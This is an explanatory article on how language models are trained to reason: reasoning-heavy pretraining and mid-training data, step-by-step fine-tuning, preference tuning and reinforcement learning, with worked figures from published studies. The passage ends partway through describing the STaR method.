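# Training language models to reason better: reasoning-heavy data, step-by-step fine-tuning and reward

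## What methods strengthen a language model's reasoning, and where do they fit in its training?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it some ability to solve problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics and programming tasks. AI researchers usually mean only this ability when they speak of a model's reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that writes out intermediate steps as it works through a task, and warns against taking the word to mean that the program reasons as people do.

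A language model's ability to reason tends to be weak and erratic after the first stage of training. Developers have several ways to strengthen it, each used at a particular stage of training.

### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text is "7 + 5 = 12" and the model gave "12" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61; at a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write text, the trained model picks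 a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

This objective does not distinguish true statements from common ones. A model learns from a sloppy proof in the same way as from a sound one, so both the choice of text and the later training matter.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one of the fullest published accounts of the whole training sequence. It gives the data and the amounts for each stage of training two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The first and longest stage is pretraining, which is next-token prediction on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76% of the mix, academic documents about 14%, program code 7% and mathematical web pages under 3%. Other developers use much more data. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) lists 30 trillion tokens for one of its two models and 48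 trillion for the other, although some of that is images and audio.

The next stage, mid-training, keeps the pretraining objective but uses a narrower range of text. For Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the pretraining amount. Roughly a fifth was synthetic mathematics, another fifth was code, about 14% was question-and-answer material, 8% was reasoning traces written by other models, and 6% was instructions with responses. Most of the rest was filtered web text, which keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining. A short further stage trained the models to handle long documents and produced the base models, the starting point for all later training. Building them took over 90% of the project's computing.

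The term mid-training is recent and loosely defined. It reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes the lack of a standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the first and more than the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that mid-training typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens and is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning rather than teach it new knowledge. That description of its purpose does not fully fit Olmo 3, whose developers also chose mid-training text to improve the model's general knowledge. Mid-training data can also be mixed into the last part of pretraining instead of being used in a separate phase, and *Training Foundation Models with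 a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the two approaches.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. It still predicts the next token, but the penalty usually applies only to the tokens of the answer, while the question serves as context. Olmo 3's developers used about 2.3 million examples, many of them different solutions to the same question. They took many of the questions from existing collections, and for most of the reasoning examples they used traces from two stronger open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

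Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts probability from the worse towards the better. To train Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built pairs for 200,000 prompts, using a 32-billion-parameter model to write the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family to write the rejected ones. They had first tried further fine-tuning on the larger model's traces alone, which made Olmo 3 worse. The model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers after imitation had stopped helping.

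The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts in this stage. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran tests. Researchers call rewards from such automatic checks verifiable rewards. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so another language model scored the responses.

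*ZGCM-1* (2026), from a Chinese team that likewise released its data and training code, follows a similar plan with different proportions and without preference tuning:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Ettinger and colleagues: Olmo 3 | *ZGCM-1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad text, mostly from the web | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 4.2 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Narrower mix with more mathematics, code and reasoning | 100 billion tokens | 600 billion tokens, including long documents |
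| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with shorter text | 50 or 100 billion tokens | part of mid-training |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 2.3 million examples | 4.9 million examples |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 200,000 prompts | none |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts, with a reward | 105,000 prompts | mathematics, code and general tasks |

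The rows use different units. A single reasoning example may run to thousands of tokens, so the later stages are larger than the counts suggest, but they are still small beside pretraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of mid-training. The order of the later stages varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made RL for reasoning widely known, alternated fine-tuning and RL in four steps: fine-tuning, RL, fine-tuning on the best outputs from that RL, then RL again.

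### Chain of thought and the experiments of 2022

Before developers trained models specifically to reason, researchers got better answers from existing models by prompting them to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps are called a chain of thought.

In an example from 2022, a language model was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered directly with 27, which is wrong. A step-by-step answer first works out 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Once the model has written the 3, it can read that number back as part of its input when it predicts what comes next, whereas a direct answer requires it to produce the result in one go.

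Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters. They did no training. They placed eight solved problems in front of each new question, in one condition with bare answers and in the other with the steps written out, and the models followed whichever pattern they saw. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the percentages of correct answers included these:

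| Model | Parameters | Bare answers | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Google's largest PaLM model more than tripled its score, passing the previous best result of 55%, which had required fine-tuning on such problems and a second model to check the answers. The small models' scores stayed the same or fell, and they wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but their results do not support such an exact number, since PaLM also tripled its score at 62 billion. The gain also depended on the task. On problems that need only one operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% whether or not it wrote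 out steps.

The experiment included controls for explanations other than the steps themselves. One control tested whether the extra tokens help merely by giving the model more computation before it answers. LaMDA 137B, prompted to write a row of dots in place of the steps, scored 6.4%, about the same as with answers alone. Another tested whether the worked examples only help the model recall relevant knowledge. With the steps placed after the answer, the model scored 6.1%. It scored 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. On these word problems, the benefit came from working through the problem in words before answering, at least for that model.

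Wei and colleagues also read a sample of LaMDA's chains of thought. Of 50 that ended in the right answer, 48 were sound and two reached it by chance. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, a little under half had only minor errors, such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. The paper also applies the term to prompting techniques that do nothing, or do harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting was one such technique. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring, a possibility Wei and colleagues raised themselves.

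They also pointed out that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better training data might bring it out in a smaller model. The question was then which changes in training make an ability dependable once it appears under the right prompt. This mattered in practice because prompting was an unreliable way to get reasoning out of a model. In one simple test, keeping track of a coin as people flip it or leave it alone, LaMDA's accuracy was 99.6% with one researcher's worked examples and 71.4% with another's. On GSM8K, LaMDA was still wrong six times out of seven.

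Researchers have pursued three methods. The first is to include more mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in the pretraining and mid-training data. The second is to fine-tune the model on worked examples so that it writes out steps without a special prompt. The third is to reward the model's own successful attempts so that it more often uses the approaches that lead to correct answers.

### Measuring the result

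A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore compare these methods by pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

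pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 1%), its pass@1 is 1%, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average of the pass@k values for its problems.

Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 problems. The first has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The second always solves 30 of the problems and never solves the other 70. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the second model scores 30% and the first scores 1%. With 128 attempts (k = 128), the second still scores 30%, but the first scores 72%. If training turned the first model into the second, a developer who looked only at pass@1 would report a large improvement and miss that the model could no longer solve 70 of the problems.

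A rise in pass@1 means that the model has become more reliable at answering correctly on a single attempt. The rise can come entirely from problems that the model could already solve occasionally. A rise in pass@k at large k means that correct answers now turn up on problems where they were previously very rare or absent, but this does not prove that the model has gained a new skill. If a model solves a problem in 0.001% of attempts, its pass@128 on that problem is only about 0.1%, so the test can miss a solution that the model is able to produce. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing succeeds within 128 attempts about 12% of the time.

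Most of the evidence on these methods comes from mathematics, where checking an answer is cheap. Three benchmarks recur:

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes a few steps of elementary arithmetic.
- MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and many developers test on a selection of 500 of them, MATH-500.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder competition with 30 new questions a year across two papers, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

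Ettinger and colleagues found that preference tuning and RL raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score more on the 2025 AIME than on MATH. The model had little room to improve on MATH, where it scored 95.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 95.9% after preference tuning and 96.1% after RL. On AIME, it scored 66.2%, 70.7% and 72.5% after the same stages, and a much longer RL run brought the score to 78.1%. One AIME question is worth more than three percentage points, so a single attempt at the exam is a noisy measure. To reduce this noise, the researchers averaged over 32 attempts per question.

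Small models have changed the most since 2022. The smallest PaLM did worse on grade-school problems when prompted to write steps than without that prompt. ZGCM-1, which is slightly smaller at 7.4 billion parameters, scored 97.1% on MATH-500 and 75.0% on AIME 2026 after supervised fine-tuning but no RL. Size still helps, but the 2022 size threshold was based on models that had not been trained to reason.

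### The position in 2026

Almost all language models are now reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode, according to Raschka's *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, came with five or six effort settings that control how much the model reasons before it answers. The ZGCM team trained one model on examples with and without written-out reasoning, so that users can turn written-out reasoning on or off.

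Outsiders know much less about how the leading models acquired this ability. Developers of the most capable commercial models release neither the weights nor the training data. Most of the competitive models with public weights are only partly open. According to *ZGCM-1*, their developers withhold the filtering rules, the mid-training mixtures and much of the data. This also weakens research, because an experimenter who applies RL to a model with unknown pretraining data cannot tell how much of an improvement was already latent in that data, or whether the data included the test questions. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 trained by RL directly from the base model, with the RL problems filtered against the model's earlier training text. Evidence about cause and effect comes mostly from open models like this one and from small controlled experiments, and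 how far it applies to the largest commercial systems is often uncertain.

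## What does reasoning-heavy text add before fine-tuning?

Next-token prediction can teach some reasoning by itself, because some text is hard to predict without it. In a worked calculation, the token after an equals sign depends on the numbers before it, so a model that can do the calculation predicts that token better than one that can't. Most web pages contain little text like this, so developers add more: web pages about mathematics, proofs and research papers, program code, exercises with solutions, and synthetic reasoning traces written by other models.

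Solutions and traces are much scarcer than code. *PRISM*, a study of mid-training at IBM (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), lists the datasets behind its training mixes. They include more than 600 billion tokens of code and about 40 billion tokens of solutions and reasoning traces, most of which come from a single mathematical collection. Filtered mathematical web pages add about 15 billion. The code already exists, but someone has to run a model to produce each trace.

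### Collecting mathematics from the web

In an early large test of technical text, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google continued training the PaLM models and called the result Minerva (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). They collected 17.5 billion tokens of web pages containing formulas and 21 billion tokens of papers from the preprint server arXiv. They stripped the pages' formatting code but kept the mathematical notation. This technical text made up 95% of the new training mix, and the objective was still next-token prediction.

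On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the 540-billion-parameter model rose from 8.8% to 33.6%. When it wrote 64 solutions to each problem and the researchers took the most common final answer, it reached 50.3%. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 1.5% to 14.1%, which put it ahead of the original PaLM 540B. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the largest model rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%. Those problems need little technical notation, and PaLM could already solve more than half of them.

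Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a larger collection entirely from public web pages. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, describe the procedure, which later projects copied and refined. It starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

1. **Seed set.** The researchers took 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical web text, as positive examples, and 500,000 other pages from Common Crawl as negative ones.
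2. **Classifier.** They trained fastText, a small and very fast program that sorts texts by their words and short word sequences, to tell the two groups apart.
3. **Removal of duplicates.** They deleted repeated addresses and near-identical pages from Common Crawl, which left 40 billion pages.
4. **Retrieval and filtering.** The classifier scored every page, and the researchers kept only the top of the ranking, 40 billion tokens in the first round. They trained test models on different amounts to judge where to cut.
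5. **A better seed set.** The first classifier missed many mathematical pages because its positive examples were too alike. The researchers looked for websites where it had already collected more than 10% of the pages, marked by hand which addresses on those sites held mathematics, and added the missed pages to the seed set. Then they trained a new classifier and searched again.
6. **Removal of benchmark questions.** They deleted any passage that shared a run of ten words with a test such as GSM8K or MATH. For shorter test items, they looked for exact matches of at least three words.

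In the fourth round, nearly 98% of what the classifier found was already in the collection, so collection stopped at 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens. The last step filters out only exact copies of test questions, so a page that rewords a test question stays in.

To compare this corpus with earlier ones, Shao and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each, for 150 billion tokens every time:

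| Training text | Size in billions of tokens | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | – | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| MathPile | 8.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeekMath corpus | 120.2 | 23.8 | 13.6 |

These runs don't separate the effects of corpus size and quality. Training on 150 billion tokens took about 17 passes through MathPile but little more than one through the DeepSeekMath corpus. Size doesn't fully explain the difference in results, though, because the DeepSeekMath corpus was already ahead of Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, which is only one pass through Proof-Pile-2.

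More than 85% of MathPile consists of arXiv papers, and the DeepSeek team concluded that training on such papers brought no notable improvement on any of its mathematical benchmarks. Papers made up almost half of Minerva's training mix, but Google's published comparison did not separate their effect from that of web pages, so most of the improvement may have come from the web pages. By contrast, models that trained on code before mathematics solved more problems, even when they could not run programs.

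The full-size DeepSeekMath model, with 7 billion parameters, started from a code model and trained on a further 500 billion tokens. Of these, 56% came from the new corpus, 20% were ordinary program code, 10% were general text and 4% were mathematical code. The remaining 10% were arXiv papers, despite the negative finding about them. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 36.2% on MATH, slightly more than the 540-billion-parameter Minerva.

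Later collections changed the seed set and then began rewriting the pages. *MegaMath* (2025) describes a classifier trained on two million seed documents, chosen partly using a language model's ratings of how mathematical each page was. The classifier scored above 90% on pages like those it had trained on, which hid much weaker performance on other pages. *OctoThinker* adds a step in which a 70-billion-parameter model rewrites the noisy pages that the classifier has found. Text that counts as web data in a current training mix may therefore be partly synthetic.

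### Procedures and memorised answers

A model might do better at mathematics after all this reading simply because it has seen the answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this possibility by tracing a model's answers back to individual pretraining documents. The direct way would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes, which nobody can do for millions of documents. They used influence functions instead, which estimate the change from the finished model:

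influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer and L for the training penalty on the document. The first gradient, ∇f, is the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more likely. The second, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. The matrix H describes how the overall penalty curves, and is used to convert that push into a change in the parameters. A document has a high score if training on it changes the parameters in a way that makes the answer more likely.

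The researchers scored 5 million documents for two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 math questions, which involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or simple linear equations.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The researchers found documents in the sample containing the result of a step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents had little influence.

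For all 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included pages that explained the method, either as a formula or as a short program. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas factual questions mostly depended on separate documents. One would expect this if the model had learned a method from many examples of its use. Code and pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were far more common among the most influential documents than chance would predict.

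The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the pretraining data, so the decisive ones might lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such elementary arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports their view. They chose types of problem the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the result may not extend to problems at the edge of a model's ability. Developers also can't use the result to decide which code to add, because code was over-represented both among the documents that made correct reasoning more likely and among those that made it less likely.

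### Reasoning examples during pretraining

If a model learns procedures from text, developers still have to decide whether to mix worked solutions into pretraining or save them for fine-tuning, which is far cheaper. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest public experiments on this choice, run at the chip maker NVIDIA. The researchers trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens.

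The baseline used only a general corpus, which already included mathematics and code. For the other three models, questions with reasoned answers replaced 20% of that corpus. The first model's questions and answers came from a large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens (56% mathematics, 17% code, and 27% science and general reasoning), with answers averaging about 550 tokens. The second model's came from a small, curated collection of 1.2 million examples, with answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens. The third model used both collections.

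All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 4.8 million samples. The baseline and the model that had used both collections also went through RL with verifiable rewards. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on the curated set | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Small, curated | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
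| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Each column averages a different and mostly harder set of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 19% after RL, which is the difference in percentage points between the best variant (56.7) and the baseline (37.9). In relative terms, the score rose by about half. The paper also reports a 39% improvement on the AIME competition problems, but its results show the average over the two years tested rising from 14.2% to 39.6%, a gain of 25 points.

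Part of the final 19-point gap comes from the baseline getting worse. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 61.7% after pretraining, 52.1% after fine-tuning and 41.1% after RL, although the testing method changed between the first two scores. The other model scored 72.9% after RL, and the difference on this test accounts for about 4 of the 19 points. The baseline may have lost its ability to give a usable answer in the required format as much as its ability to reason.

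Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters most in pretraining and quality most in fine-tuning. After pretraining, the model trained on the varied collection scored 9 points higher than the one trained on the curated collection. The 11% in the paper's abstract corresponds to that model's lead over the baseline. But the curated collection holds at least 12 billion tokens, so filling 200 billion tokens with it could take up to 17 passes, whereas the varied collection was large enough to need no repeats. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of variety from the harm of repetition.

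In fine-tuning, the order reversed. The models with reasoning data in their pretraining averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the curated set and 31.5% after the varied set. Much of what the paper calls quality seems to be length. Fine-tuning on only the longest 2% or so of the varied set raised the average from 32.8% to 42.7%, but made the model worse at following instructions. Doubling the amount of unfiltered varied data left the average unchanged and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points.

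Adding curated data to the varied collection made no difference to scores after pretraining but raised them by 4 points after fine-tuning. The researchers call this a latent benefit. There may be a simpler explanation, since the fine-tuning set was the same curated collection and this model had already been trained on it.

The researchers then tested whether the baseline could catch up with twice as much fine-tuning. Its average rose to 34.0%, still 3 points below the weakest of the other models. The paper gives this improvement as 7.4 points, apparently because it starts from an average over several fine-tuning sets. The like-for-like figure is 4.1 points, which Akter and colleagues use in their web summary.

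All four models used about the same compute, since they had the same number of pretraining tokens and the same standard fine-tuning, but they did not get the same amount of reasoning data. Three of them were trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning examples before fine-tuning. The baseline's extra fine-tuning made up perhaps 48 billion tokens of that difference, assuming 10,000 tokens per example. The paper's stated problem is how best to divide a fixed budget of reasoning data between the two stages, but none of its experiments held that budget fixed. Its results are good evidence that a large amount of early reasoning data helps and that doubling the fine-tuning does not replace it. They do not show whether the same tokens help more before fine-tuning than during it.

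Some evidence from other areas suggests that the timing of training data matters in its own right. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites safety research in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned later. It recommends mixing specialist text into general pretraining data so that no batch consists mostly of specialist text.

### Mid-training as preparation for reinforcement learning

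Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining to test a data mix, so much recent work uses mid-training, which starts from a model that has already been pretrained. Current mixes are similar. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the official mixes of three open model families, OLMo, SmolLM3 and Youtu-LLM, all combine general web text with code, mathematics and scientific reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the developers of the MiMo models raised mathematics and code to 70% of the mix over three stages. Developers choose the proportions mostly by trial and error. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares several mixes for an 8-billion-parameter model, including one made only of code. Only the mix of general text, mathematics and code improved every benchmark, and the developers used it for a 150-billion-token run.

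One purpose of this stage is to make later RL work, because RL can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some of the model's attempts. This limit became a practical problem in early 2025, when researchers found that the same RL procedure greatly improved China's Qwen models but did little for Meta's Llama models of the same size.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical RL, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 30%.

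Before RL, Qwen's answers already showed four useful behaviours more often than Llama's: checking a result, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed them and repeated the RL. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen, and did just as well when the example solutions showed the behaviours but all ended in wrong answers. With examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, it reached only 30–35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

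Those examples all came from the puzzle itself, so the researchers next tried to produce the same effect with general mathematical text. Checking and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical web collections. Finished mathematics usually leaves out failed attempts. The researchers selected one set of documents that contained these behaviours and another that contained almost none, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. After further training on the first set and then RL, Llama performed about as well as Qwen, while the second set helped little. The same model rewrote both sets into the same format, so neither the format nor the larger model's rewriting explains the difference.

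That is only about one twelve-thousandth as much text as Olmo 3's mid-training used, so it probably didn't teach Llama much mathematics. More likely, it made a way of working through problems common enough for RL to reinforce. But Countdown particularly rewards trial and error, and the researchers expect other tasks to depend on other behaviours.

*OctoThinker* examines the same two model families on ordinary mathematics problems. Under RL, the 3-billion-parameter Llama tended to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. After mid-training on 20 billion tokens of high-quality mathematical web pages, the same RL produced large gains. Another well-known mathematical corpus led to only slight gains, and the repetition continued. Making long chains of thought a tenth of the mix improved the results further but made RL unstable, with sudden drops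 in accuracy. After longer mid-training on 220 billion tokens, followed by RL, Llama matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The benefits of mid-training often did not show in tests before RL, so a developer who uses those tests to choose a data mix may choose the wrong one.

Runwal and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens raised mathematics scores by 15 to 40 points and code scores by 5 to 12. After mid-training and RL, the models averaged 29–42% on six reasoning benchmarks, up from under 12% for the base models. Applying RL directly to most of those base models left AIME scores near zero. The choice of mid-training text mattered more than the choice of RL problems. When the text included scientific reasoning, RL added 17 to 28 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level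 science. Varying the mix of RL problems changed the average by less than 2 points.

Mid-training lowered some scores on general tests, though the study reports that it preserved general ability. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the average over six general tests barely changed, from 66.2% to 66.5%, because one of them, GSM8K, rose by 18 points. The other five fell by about 3 points on average, and two tests of common sense fell by more than 5 points each.

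Another approach is to add the missing reasoning to ordinary text. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, had a 120-billion-parameter model insert short thoughts at suitable points in web documents. They first trained Llama 3 8B on the expanded text with next-token prediction. Then they used RL: given the beginning of a passage, the model wrote its own thoughts and a continuation, and earned a reward of 1 if a judge model found the continuation close enough to the original, and 0 otherwise. Finally, every version went through the same RL on mathematics problems. The average scores over five benchmarks were:

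| Mid-training before the final RL | Mid-training tokens | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary text | 10.5 billion | 16.5 |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 10.5 billion | 34.8 |
| Text with inserted thoughts, then RL on continuations | 11 billion | 38.4 |

The researchers describe the result as a 3.2-fold improvement over RL without mid-training, but the weak starting model inflates that figure. That model scored 1.2% on GSM8K before any of this training, so it probably failed to produce answers in the expected form, which almost any training on solutions would have fixed. The comparison between ordinary and expanded text is fairer because the token counts match. However, a much stronger model wrote the inserted thoughts, so some of the gain comes from distillation.

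A stronger starting model benefited far less. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the expanded text, its MATH-500 score fell from 74.9% to 57.3%, and the RL on continuations only brought it back to 74.6%. Qwen3's earlier training probably included plenty of good reasoning text already, and imitating different text disturbed what the model had learned.

A model can also write its own mid-training data, without a stronger teacher. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), a model trained before RL on its own solutions, written with up to 64 different strategies. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved an average of 48% of problems across the benchmarks, compared with 44% after RL alone, and up to 23% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 17%. The gap widened with more attempts, which suggests that the varied solutions gave RL more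 approaches to work with.

### A theory of why the stages need different data

These experiments favour broad data early, a smaller amount of demanding data in fine-tuning, and RL on tasks that the model can already partly do. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for a much simpler task than language. A small network sees example inputs x and outputs y, where y = ⟨w, x⟩, and has to estimate the hidden weights w. It writes down a series of estimates, each based on the last, which serves as its chain of thought. In this setup, fine-tuning penalises errors in every estimate, while RL penalises only the error in the final one.

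The main idea survives in one dimension. Suppose that the inputs had variance s₀ in pretraining and have variance s in the new task. With long prompts, each step then multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − s/s₀, so after k steps the error is

error after k steps ≈ (1 − s/s₀)^k × initial error

If pretraining covered this kind of input well, with s₀ = 1, and the new task has s = 1.5, each step halves the size of the error, and three steps leave an eighth of it. If pretraining hardly covered it, with s₀ = 0.1, and the new task has s = 0.6, each step multiplies the error by five, and three steps make it 125 times larger. The variance rose by 0.5 in both cases. Training on the final estimate alone can refine the first model. The second lacks the coverage that balanced pretraining would have given it, so the same training has to take tiny steps over a great deal of data to keep the error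 from growing.

Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it corrects each step separately, so it can teach what the model did not learn well in pretraining. The most useful examples are those the pretrained model does poorly on. But the examples also contain a little unrelated variation, and fitting more and more of them damages what the model had already learned. In experiments with a 9.5-million-parameter network, adding fine-tuning examples first lowered the error and then raised it, while adding data for final-answer training kept lowering it.

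The theory matches the NVIDIA results on fine-tuning, but its version of RL differs greatly from the real procedure. The network never samples several attempts or receives a reward, and Javanmard and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the analysis applies to language models. The theory also doesn't specify how many fine-tuning examples a language model should have. The developers of Olmo 3 and ZGCM-1 used millions, far more than the theory's result in favor of small sets might suggest.

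## How does fine-tuning on step-by-step examples work?

Even after training on a lot of worked mathematics, a base model may respond to a question by stating a number straight away or by writing another question, because both are common on web pages. Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions teaches it to work through the problem instead.

### The training objective

The objective is the next-token penalty from pretraining, applied only to the solution. For a question x and an example solution made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the penalty is

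L(θ) = − Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over all T tokens. Lowering it means raising the probability of each token of the solution, given the question and the solution's earlier tokens.

Suppose the question is "A tray holds 4 rows of 6 eggs. A cook uses 5. How many are left?" and the example solution is "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19." Before training, a model might give four of these tokens the following probabilities:

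| Token to copy | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "4", at the very start | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| "24", after "4 × 6 =" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "24", at the start of the second step | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| "19", after "24 − 5 =" | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Here, 1 − p is 0.90 for the opening "4" and 0.05 for the first "24". This model can already multiply, so the example teaches it very little arithmetic. It mostly teaches the model to begin with the working and to go on to a second step. If the model couldn't multiply, training would raise the score of the "24" much more.

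The training objective doesn't measure whether the solution is correct. If the example contained "4 × 6 = 26", training would raise the probability of "26", and the update would be large because the model gives that token a low probability. The objective would also penalise the model for giving a higher probability to "6 × 4", which is equally correct. During training, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, not from tokens it generated itself.

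### Examples from people and from the model itself

People wrote the early sets. For GSM8K, published in 2021, OpenAI hired people to write both the problems and the solutions, 7,473 of them for training. This is expensive, and as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues noted in *STaR* (2022), nobody can do it for every interesting kind of problem. Final answers are much easier to come by. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a final answer for every problem but worked solutions for only about ten:

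1. The model sees the worked solutions in its prompt and writes an explanation and an answer for every problem in the set.
2. A program keeps the explanations that end in the right answer and discards the rest.
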